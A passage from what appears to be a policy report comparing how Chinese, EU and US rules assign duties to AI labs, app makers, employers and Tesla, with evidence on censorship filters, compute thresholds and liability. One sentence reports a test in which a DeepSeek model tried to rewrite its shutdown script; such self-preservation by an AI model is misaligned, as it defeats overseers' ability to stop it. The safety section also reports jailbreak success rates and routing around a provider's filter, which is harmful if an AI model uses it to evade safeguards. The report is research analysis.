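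A provider is legally responsible for what its service generates and must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources. Article 4 requires content to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans incitement to subversion or separatism, along with terrorism, obscenity and ethnic hatred. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, report it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Compliance can therefore require changing the model's weights. A lab with its own chatbot can do this, but an app maker that rents the lab's model can usually only filter the answers.

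Chinese law also defines a role further up the value chain. The 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, sound and images) cover "technical supporters" as well as service providers, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Both must file their algorithms if the algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

### Filing a model and registering an app

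The first draft of the Measures required every provider to apply for a security assessment before launching a public service. The final text limits this requirement to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). Providers of these services must also file their algorithms.

Regulators now run two procedures. A service normally files with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). An app that directly calls an already filed model only needs to register with the local branch. The table combines the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), with earlier counts from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

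| | Filed services | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| New in January and February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| New in September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total on 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In ten months, filings grew by 66% and registrations by 120%. The faster growth in registrations doesn't show that companies choose this lighter procedure to avoid filing, since most app makers would rent a model anyway. But it does give them a reason to use a filed model, and if they use it through the lab's own API, the lab's filters stay in place. The notice doesn't specify whether an app "directly" calls a filed model when its maker has downloaded and fine-tuned the weights.

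Apps must also display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, so the public can see which apps rely on a filed model. The EU's model rules do not require this.

The filing duty in the Measures covers certain public services and does not clearly cover a model that a lab only offers for download. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Measures more broadly, writing that they require government approval of all Chinese models before release.

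### What changed in 2026

China still has no general AI law, and its new rules in 2026 also concern services. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that measures on companion chatbots and other human-like services took effect in July. In the same month, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft revision of its general rules for internet services. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft adds a section on services that use AI, which covers labels for generated content and the handling of major AI safety risks.

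The regulator has also begun to list filings for AI services that run on a phone. It listed seven in July and August and three in September and October. If the model works offline, the provider can't rely on a filter on its own servers, so it has to build the safeguards into the weights or the phone's software. These filings show that the provider role depends on offering a service to the public, wherever the model runs.

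Merits & Tree reports that in the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, over six times the number of services and apps on the two official lists.

The government has not restricted open weights in the same way. In July, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "controllability", and Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. Large releases have continued. In November, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reported that Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the world's largest open-source model.

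### Political censorship in the hosted service

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Arbabi and Kerschbaum put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to eight models or model versions. Two of the eight were DeepSeek's R1, accessed through DeepSeek's own service and through Amazon's cloud. They measured how much the answers differed between models, using a text-similarity score and another AI model that graded evasiveness.

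R1's answers stood out from those of mostly Western models when they came from DeepSeek's service, but not when they came from Amazon's. On 100 sensitive questions about the United States, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable, so DeepSeek's service was not just more cautious about politics in general. The scores don't measure how often a model refuses, and they can't show whether DeepSeek had added a filter or was running a differently trained version.

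Error messages are better evidence of a filter. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sent 646 sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, to DeepSeek's API. Some requests returned only the error "Content Exists Risk". *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan, reports similar errors from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and infers that a server blocked the questions before they reached the model.

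A filter may apply to only one way of reaching a model. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Moonshot's API rejected 20 questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". When the researchers sent the same questions through an intermediary, which passed them to Moonshot's own servers, Kimi answered them all. The main trigger was the name of a Chinese political leader in a company's annual report. Such refusals were rare in this kind of work, with 18 remaining in the final data from 23,736 attempts across eight models from Chinese providers.

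### Political censorship in the weights

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues found in *R1dacted* (2025) that R1 still censors some political topics when it runs on a private computer, without DeepSeek's filters. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, removed any that three other models flagged as unsafe or harmful, and kept about 10,030 that R1 alone censored. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97% of these questions and openly refused the rest.

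These results conflict with the Amazon comparison less than they seem to. Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 had censored, so their total does not show how often R1 censors. Arbabi and Kerschbaum measured typical behaviour on 100 questions, where occasional stock answers might not stand out. Amazon may also have set up the model differently.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models with 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some requests differed only in whether they concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China, and the difference also appeared among open-weight models. Liu and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate refusals caused by training from those caused by filters in the service.

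A company that distils a hosted model may also copy some of the effects of the service's filter into its own model's weights. Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers from DeepSeek's service, and it became measurably more evasive after a single pass through the data.

The timing of model releases offers some evidence that the law matters. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, ChatGLM refused 10% of them, while the other three Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. The non-Chinese models refused less than 3%. ChatGLM may have refused less than the other Chinese models because the version tested came out before the Measures took effect, but its academic origins may also explain the difference. Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish cause.

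Regulators have also looked at both the weights and the filters. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign as saying that the AI company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the software company 360 had improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### Safety refusals with and without the filter

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the clearest safety figures because it tests the same models with and without the company's filter. The filter checks each user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, another DeepSeek model, V3, reads the question and the answer and decides whether to withdraw the answer.

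DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. It used GPT-4o to judge the answers. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Version | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
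| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% |
| V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% |

On ordinary questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers by two-thirds. It also blocked some good answers, lowering the share that were both safe and useful from 69% to 64%. Under jailbreaks, the filter provided almost all of R1's protection. Without the filter, about three-quarters of R1's answers to ordinary questions were safe or were refusals, so the model itself had some safety training.

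Not every failure in such tests is dangerous. On HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, the filter raised R1's score from 35.0 to 89.3 out of 100. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score without the filter partly to copyright failures, such as supplying song lyrics on request.

DeepSeek advises anyone who builds a service on R1 to add a similar filter. The Measures do not require one outside China, so each company there can decide whether to use one, as with the filters Meta publishes for Llama.

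The gap was still large in late 2026. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, describes a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. The model tried this in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them.

### What the comparison shows about legal roles

The pattern partly fits the legal roles, because the hosted service adds restrictions on subjects that the Measures cover. But companies without such a duty also add restrictions to their hosted services. Arbabi and Kerschbaum also asked 50 questions about Meta and found that Meta's chatbot gave unusual answers, while the downloadable Llama 4 did not. China's rules can't explain that difference, but Meta's interest in protecting its reputation may.

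Filters are also easier to update than models. A company can add a name to a keyword list within minutes of a news event, whereas retraining a model takes longer and may harm its other abilities. Even a lab with no legal duties might therefore put the rules it expects to change most often in the service.

The censorship in R1's weights is harder to explain by legal roles alone. DeepSeek could have met the Measures' requirements for a public service by keeping all the political restrictions in its filter, and still published uncensored weights. It may have trained one model for both the service and the download because a second version would cost more, or because it worried about how officials would react to uncensored weights. The studies do not show which motive applied. None of them compares the same lab's service before and after the Measures took effect, or its service inside China with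 one it offers only abroad.

A law that covers only public services is better suited to political control than to preventing dangerous uses. Such a rule in mainland China can limit what people there read even if a programmer in Lyon runs an uncensored copy of a model, but a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers is dangerous wherever it runs. DeepSeek's filter serves both aims, since its standards include compliance with local policies as well as bans on help with weapons and hacking. When someone downloads the weights, they get the model without that filter, which weakens protection from dangerous uses far more than it weakens political control.

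In a policy published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights, so a model that is safe enough to run behind DeepSeek's filter will not automatically be available for download.

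## Was it law or business that drove these choices?

A company can end up with lighter legal duties without having aimed for them. Showing that a law caused a product decision means showing that the company would have decided differently without it, which is hard because companies rarely publish their reasons. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act in 2025. In a newer example, the owner of two Stable Diffusion models retired them partly because of the Act. The two best-documented cases involve a New York City law on hiring software and California's rules for self-driving cars.

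### What would count as evidence

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A rule may be the reason a company changes a product shortly before the rule takes effect, but it can't explain a change made before anyone had proposed it. Labs kept models in-house before the AI Act existed, for example, so the Act did not start that practice, although it could prolong it.

A comparison between jurisdictions is more convincing, because the company and the product stay the same. Suppose the vendor in the hiring case sells its tool with a candidate score in Texas and without one in Ireland. The reason may be that Irish customers don't want scores. But if the vendor drops the score in every country that regulates scoring and keeps it everywhere else, customer preference is an unlikely explanation.

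Companies also explain their choices, most usefully in internal e-mails, where the writer has little reason to mislead colleagues. Letters to regulators are less candid, but lying in them is risky. Public statements are the weakest evidence, since a company may blame regulation for a decision it made for other reasons, perhaps to pressure legislators.

Companies that want to avoid a rule with a numerical threshold should cluster just below it. French labour law adds many duties when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that the number of French firms bulges just below that size and drops sharply at it. This suggests that firms are responding to the law, since it is hard to think of a business reason for so many to stop at 49.

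### Lobbying over who carries the duties

Companies have been most open about the roles they prefer when talking to legislators. In September 2022, while the EU was deciding how to treat general-purpose AI, OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default. TIME magazine obtained and published the paper in June 2023. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though others could put it to high-risk uses. According to TIME, Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties belonged with whoever applied AI to a high-risk use (in the hiring case, the vendor rather than the lab).

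The EU's governments were receptive. Their draft of December 2022 would have released a general-purpose supplier from high-risk duties if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. A year later France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the largest models, and the head of the French lab Mistral argued publicly that the Act should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. The labs got only part of what they wanted, because the final Act also gives them duties for their models.

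A company's statements to legislators are a poor guide to what it will do. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice.

The news site The Record reported in March 2024 that Workday, which sells hiring software, had promoted model legislation on automated decisions in several US states. Some state bills from that period, such as California's AB 331, covered a tool only if its maker had designed and marketed it to make important decisions or to be a "controlling factor" in them. A vendor could then argue that its score only informs a recruiter, who makes the decision.

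Other bills concern liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many civil claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product. The developer would have to publish information about the product's abilities and limits, and the professional would remain responsible for using it carefully. In April 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophes. A developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

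Not every lab lobbies for lighter duties. Anthropic, for example, endorsed California's SB 53, which applies to it. Labs that do lobby for lighter duties may also sincerely believe that the user of a system can best prevent harm, and for some uses they are right.

Lobbying shows which role a company wants, but not that it has changed a product to get that role. If the lobbying succeeds, the company doesn't need to change the product. A vendor whose tool falls outside the definition from the start can keep selling it unchanged, so a lack of visible product changes does not prove that a law's role definitions had no effect.

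In October 2022, a commenter on New York City's draft rules asked the city to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition that determines which tools its hiring law regulates. The comment is available on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* page. The city kept both terms, but *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of such comments, which concluded that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

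### Employers that decide whether a law applies to them

The city's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city does not require any particular result.

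Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the employer must do one of three things:

- rely on the tool's output alone;
- give the output more weight than any other criterion;
- use it to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had pointed to.

Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and gives experience and a work sample 30% each, so the law applies. The second gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, so it needs no audit, even though a low score can still keep an applicant from getting the job.

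Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied what employers did with this freedom. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen applicant might. The researchers found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time. The employers came from a pool chosen mainly because they hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

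An employer that published no audit may have used no such software, decided that the law didn't cover the software it used, or audited its tool and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations and call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance." Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell which of the others are breaking the law.

Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, though the published results do not show how many of these used hiring software at all. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. This is unusually good evidence that the law drove the choice, because the company limited its decision to one jurisdiction and named the law as the reason. The decision is also hard to criticise,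 because applicants in the city avoided an unaudited tool, although nobody knows whether the process that replaced it was fairer.

Other employers seemed to comply partly with the law while suggesting that it did not cover them. One published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers. Several told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them. Two months after the law took effect, Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* described interpretations that companies might be using to avoid publishing an audit.

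The published audits were suspiciously favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a related project that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Those clients were breaking the law rather than using a gap in it. Wright and colleagues point out that the fine of up to $1,500 a day adds up to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. On this explanation, discrimination law drove the employers' decision by making an unfavourable audit dangerous to publish.

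A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues gave similar results. By November 2024, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since some tracking software only stores applications and doesn't score applicants.

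### Weak enforcement as a rival explanation

An employer that expects no penalty does not need to find a loophole in the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. City staff had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and according to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible.

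The 17 potential violations are little help in understanding employers that decided the law didn't apply to them. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. The problems involved matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. Timko and Schmidt work for a company that sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. In its reply to the Comptroller, the city said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to create a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints.

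Enforcement has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities under its new commissioner and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Employers' responses will help show why they stayed silent before. If they publish audits of tools they already use, weak enforcement was probably the main reason. If they instead reduce the weight of the score until it is no longer the largest factor, they are choosing how the law classifies their tools.

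### Tesla's two descriptions of one product

Tesla explained its classification to a regulator in writing. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. California requires companies to get a permit to test or deploy autonomous vehicles and to report on their tests, but these rules do not cover Level 2.

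In late 2020 Tesla was testing City Streets, a feature of the package it sold as "Full Self-Driving", or FSD. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked about it, Tesla argued explicitly about its legal category. Its lawyer replied that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system", in a letter quoted by Carscoops. Tesla also wrote that City Streets "does not make it autonomous under the DMV's definition", according to CarBuzz's *Tesla Confirms Full Self Driving Fallacy We All Knew*.

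Tesla told the DMV that even the final version of City Streets would stay at Level 2, and that it would get any required permits before releasing anything more advanced. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Elon Musk, was promising the public a Level 5 system by the end of the year, according to Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*. Electrek saw no contradiction, because a later version could go beyond City Streets, but it saw "a company actively trying to avoid being regulated". According to Electrek, Tesla also said it tested its autonomous system on private roads in California and on public roads in states with looser disclosure rules, a difference that fits a legal motive.

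Yet the driver-assistance classification also fitted the product. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reported that Tesla had told the DMV the software could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones or debris on the road. A car with those limits needs a supervising driver whatever the law requires. An article from the law and technology centre Stanford CIS (2021) accepted that FSD worked as driver assistance but called it "aspirationally an automated driving system", because Tesla was developing it towards full automation. On this view, a company testing an unfinished autonomous vehicle should follow the rules for testing such vehicles, even with a driver at the wheel.

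Later rulings did not settle whether Tesla had needed a permit, because they concerned its advertising. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had argued that the DMV knew about the names for years and that free speech protected them (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). The DMV found that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them and still could not. That finding supports what Tesla told the DMV in 2020 and contradicts the impression it gave its customers.

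Tesla could comply without changing its software. It had already renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and so avoided a suspension of its licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reported that Tesla then went to court to overturn the ruling. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that customers suing Tesla could not proceed as a class. They had not proved that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

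Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla had renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but still sold it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. This is strong evidence that regulators affect the label. The evidence that the law led Tesla to require a supervising driver is weaker, because the software needed one anyway.

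In both New York and California, a product stays outside the rule because a person plays a large enough part in the decision. Yew and colleagues expect AI companies to add such "human veneers" to avoid the AI Act. A vendor could argue that software that only advises people lacks the autonomy that the Act's definition of an AI system requires. Yew and colleagues warn that people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice, so adding a reviewer may change the system's legal status without making it safer.

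### Do models cluster below the compute thresholds?

Compute thresholds should allow a test like the one on French firms. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, and California's threshold for frontier developers is 10^26. If labs designed their training runs around the law, many models would fall just below one of these thresholds and few would fall just above.

The largest labs have not treated either number as a ceiling. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. The first was GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, after the EU had fixed its threshold, and reported training compute almost four times as high. Epoch also estimated that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, had passed 10^26.

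Several well-known open-weight models fall below the EU threshold. The table gives estimates of their training compute, based on the developers' figures and the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% |
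| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 41% |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

If a lab were trying to stay just under the threshold, we would expect it to use most of the compute allowed, just as some French firms stay at 49 employees to avoid rules that apply at 50. Four of the five models below the threshold use less than half. The Chinese labs also had a reason to use less compute that was unrelated to the threshold, because American export controls limited their access to advanced chips.

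Better training methods could explain the rest. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. At that rate, matching GPT-4 would by then have taken 2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 2^(21/8), or about 3.4 × 10^24 operations. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24. The close match is partly luck, since both the rate and the GPT-4 figure are uncertain and V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on many tests. But it shows that a lab could build a model of that quality well below the threshold without considering the law.

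Labs have also changed how they spend compute. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because additional training after the main run, for example on reasoning problems, had become a better use of compute than a bigger main run. Meyers and colleagues expect distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models to make compute a worse measure of risk, and they recommend that the AI Office reconsider the thresholds. A capable model can therefore fall outside the systemic-risk duties without its developer trying to avoid them.

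Public data are too imprecise to rule out a small cluster. When a lab does not publish its compute, outsiders have to estimate it and can easily be wrong by a factor of two. They might place a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations anywhere between 4.5 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25, on either side of the line. The AI Office could test for a cluster much more reliably because it can ask labs for the actual numbers.

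### Why labs stopped publishing compute figures

OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020. In March 2023 it withheld the figure for GPT-4, along with the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. This decision came before the US government announced a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, in an executive order it has since revoked, and before EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 that December.

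Disclosure may have declined further since. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, the year the EU's rules for general-purpose models began. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the researchers changed their criteria and the companies they assessed. Compute was one of the subjects on which companies revealed least.

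Keeping the number from the public would give a lab little legal benefit, because the AI Office can still demand it. Secrecy does more to keep competitors from learning how the lab trains its models.

### How strong is the evidence for each practice?

The grades below rate only the evidence that a law drove each practice, not whether the practice is harmful. "Strong" means a company's own statement or a clear pattern points to the law, and the rival explanation does not account for that evidence well. "Moderate" means there is evidence of this kind, but the rival explanation is also plausible. "Weak" means the practice fits the law's incentives, but little else supports a legal motive.

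| Practice | Best evidence for a legal motive | Main rival explanation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for lighter roles | Companies' own papers to legislators | Sincere belief that users can best prevent harm | Strong for the preference; no evidence of a product change |
| Dropping hiring tools for New York City jobs | The company named the law and limited the change to one city | None of similar weight | Strong, but for one employer |
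| Declaring hiring software outside New York's law | 23 of 26 employers that replied said the law did not apply | No covered software, or little fear of a fine | Moderate |
| Renaming Tesla's driving software | Names changed after regulators objected, and differ by region | Ordinary rebranding | Strong |
| Classifying that software as driver assistance | Tesla's letters relied on the legal definition | The software needed a supervising driver | Moderate |
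| Retiring Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | The owner named the AI Act as one reason | Simplifying the product range | Moderate |
| Excluding Europe from a model's licence | Terms differ by territory; Meta blamed European regulation | Data protection or copyright law, not the AI Act | Strong for regulation in general; weak for the AI Act |
| Publishing weights under an open licence | Meta put its freest licence on a model that could qualify for the exemption | Attracting developers while protecting revenue from the best models | Weak |
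| Keeping fine-tuning below the one-third line | None beyond the incentive | Most products need very little training | Weak |
| Disclaiming medical or other high-risk uses | Wording follows legal definitions; OpenAI first launched ChatGPT Health outside most of Europe | Honest warnings and fear of lawsuits | Moderate |
| Keeping a model in-house | None beyond the incentive | Research advantage, safety and unfinished products | Weak |
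| Putting Chinese safeguards in the service, not the weights | Hosted versions restrict topics that Chinese rules cover | Filters are easier to update, and Meta's chatbot shows a similar pattern | Moderate |
| Operating as a platform or router without a named role | None beyond the incentive | These businesses meet ordinary demand, and legislators overlooked them | Weak |
| Training below a compute threshold | Several strong models fall below 10^25 | More efficient training and scarce chips | Weak |
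| Withholding compute figures | Transparency scores fell in the year the EU's model rules began | Competition; OpenAI stopped before the thresholds existed | Weak |

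## What makes responsibility harder to shift?

A legislator can close a gap in the law without knowing why companies use it. Because motives are so hard to prove, the most dependable remedies apply whether or not a company rearranged its business to avoid a duty. A few such rules are already law, and others are only proposals. Most also burden companies that were not avoiding anything.

### Clauses against splitting a company or selling a model

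Under California's SB 53, the revenue of a developer's affiliates counts toward the $500 million threshold for large frontier developers. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. If a group with revenue of $3 billion moved its model training into a subsidiary that earns $20 million, the subsidiary would still be over the threshold because the whole group's revenue counts. This rule adds almost no work for honest companies, because groups already add up their revenue for their accounts.

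The clause has limits. SB 53 does not expressly add affiliates' training compute together, so a group might argue that two subsidiaries that each worked on a model should be counted separately. The clause also applies only to companies under common control. In August 2024, Google licensed technology from the chatbot company Character.AI and rehired its two founders in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Fortune (2026). Such a deal can move people and technology between companies without making them affiliates.

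Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a developer kept its duties for a frontier model unless it transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model to a buyer, who then took over the duties. Without such a clause, a law that defines the developer as the company that trained the model can leave the buyer with no duties. The legislature later rewrote the act's definitions around revenue, so the 2025 text is not a reliable guide to how the law will treat transferred models from January 2027.

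The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has a broader clause that bars companies from splitting up their services, by contract or by technical means, to stay below the law's thresholds. The AI Act has no equally general rule. Such a rule would stop a company from dividing a large retraining into instalments to stay below the one-third threshold for fine-tuning, but it would not cover two unrelated vendors that each add 20% to a model's compute.

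A clause about purpose also brings back the problem of proving a motive, and companies can't be sure how a regulator will see an ordinary reorganisation. Adding up revenue or compute avoids both problems, so it is the better method where the threshold is a number.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and does not use the AI Act's roles. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

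The manufacturer is liable for a defective product. A company counts as the manufacturer if it has the product made for it or sells the product under its own name. The maker of a component is also liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. In the hiring case, the vendor is the tool's manufacturer and the lab is a component maker. The lab has a defence if the fault lay in the vendor's design or instructions and not in the model.

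A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee;
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

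This test depends on risk instead of compute. A company that removes a model's safeguards with a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning could therefore be liable as a manufacturer, even though it used far less compute than the Commission's one-third threshold.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose a companion chatbot causes a user serious psychological harm, partly because of a defect in the underlying model, and a court awards €200,000. If the chatbot's maker can pay only €30,000, the user can recover the other €170,000 from the lab that built the model. The companies can divide the cost by contract, but no contract can reduce what the user may claim.

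The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that keeps its technology secret. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A vendor that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product, so an injured person has someone to sue. As under the AI Act's open-source exemption, charging a price or collecting personal data usually makes the supply commercial. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives a model away to attract developers to its other products.

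For the hiring tool, the directive's greatest weakness is the list of harms it covers.

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The tool unfairly rejects an applicant, who loses a salary of €45,000 | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| The tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men | No, because discrimination alone does not create liability |
| The vendor exposes applicants' CVs | No, because a breach of privacy alone does not create liability |
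| A fault in the vendor's upload app wipes an applicant's family photos | Yes, because the applicant did not use this data for work |
| An applicant develops a medically recognised depression | Possibly, if the applicant can prove that a defect caused it |
| The employer loses its recruitment records | No, because only individuals can claim |

The rejected applicant therefore has to rely on other laws, such as equality law, which normally leads to a claim against the employer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some about discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

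The new directive puts most pressure on companies whose products can injure people or damage their property. It can also be harsh on a small component maker, which might owe the full compensation for a product it never saw. A small software firm can ask the manufacturer that uses its software to give up the right to recover that money from the firm, but the injured person can still claim against the firm directly.

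### Mobley v. Workday

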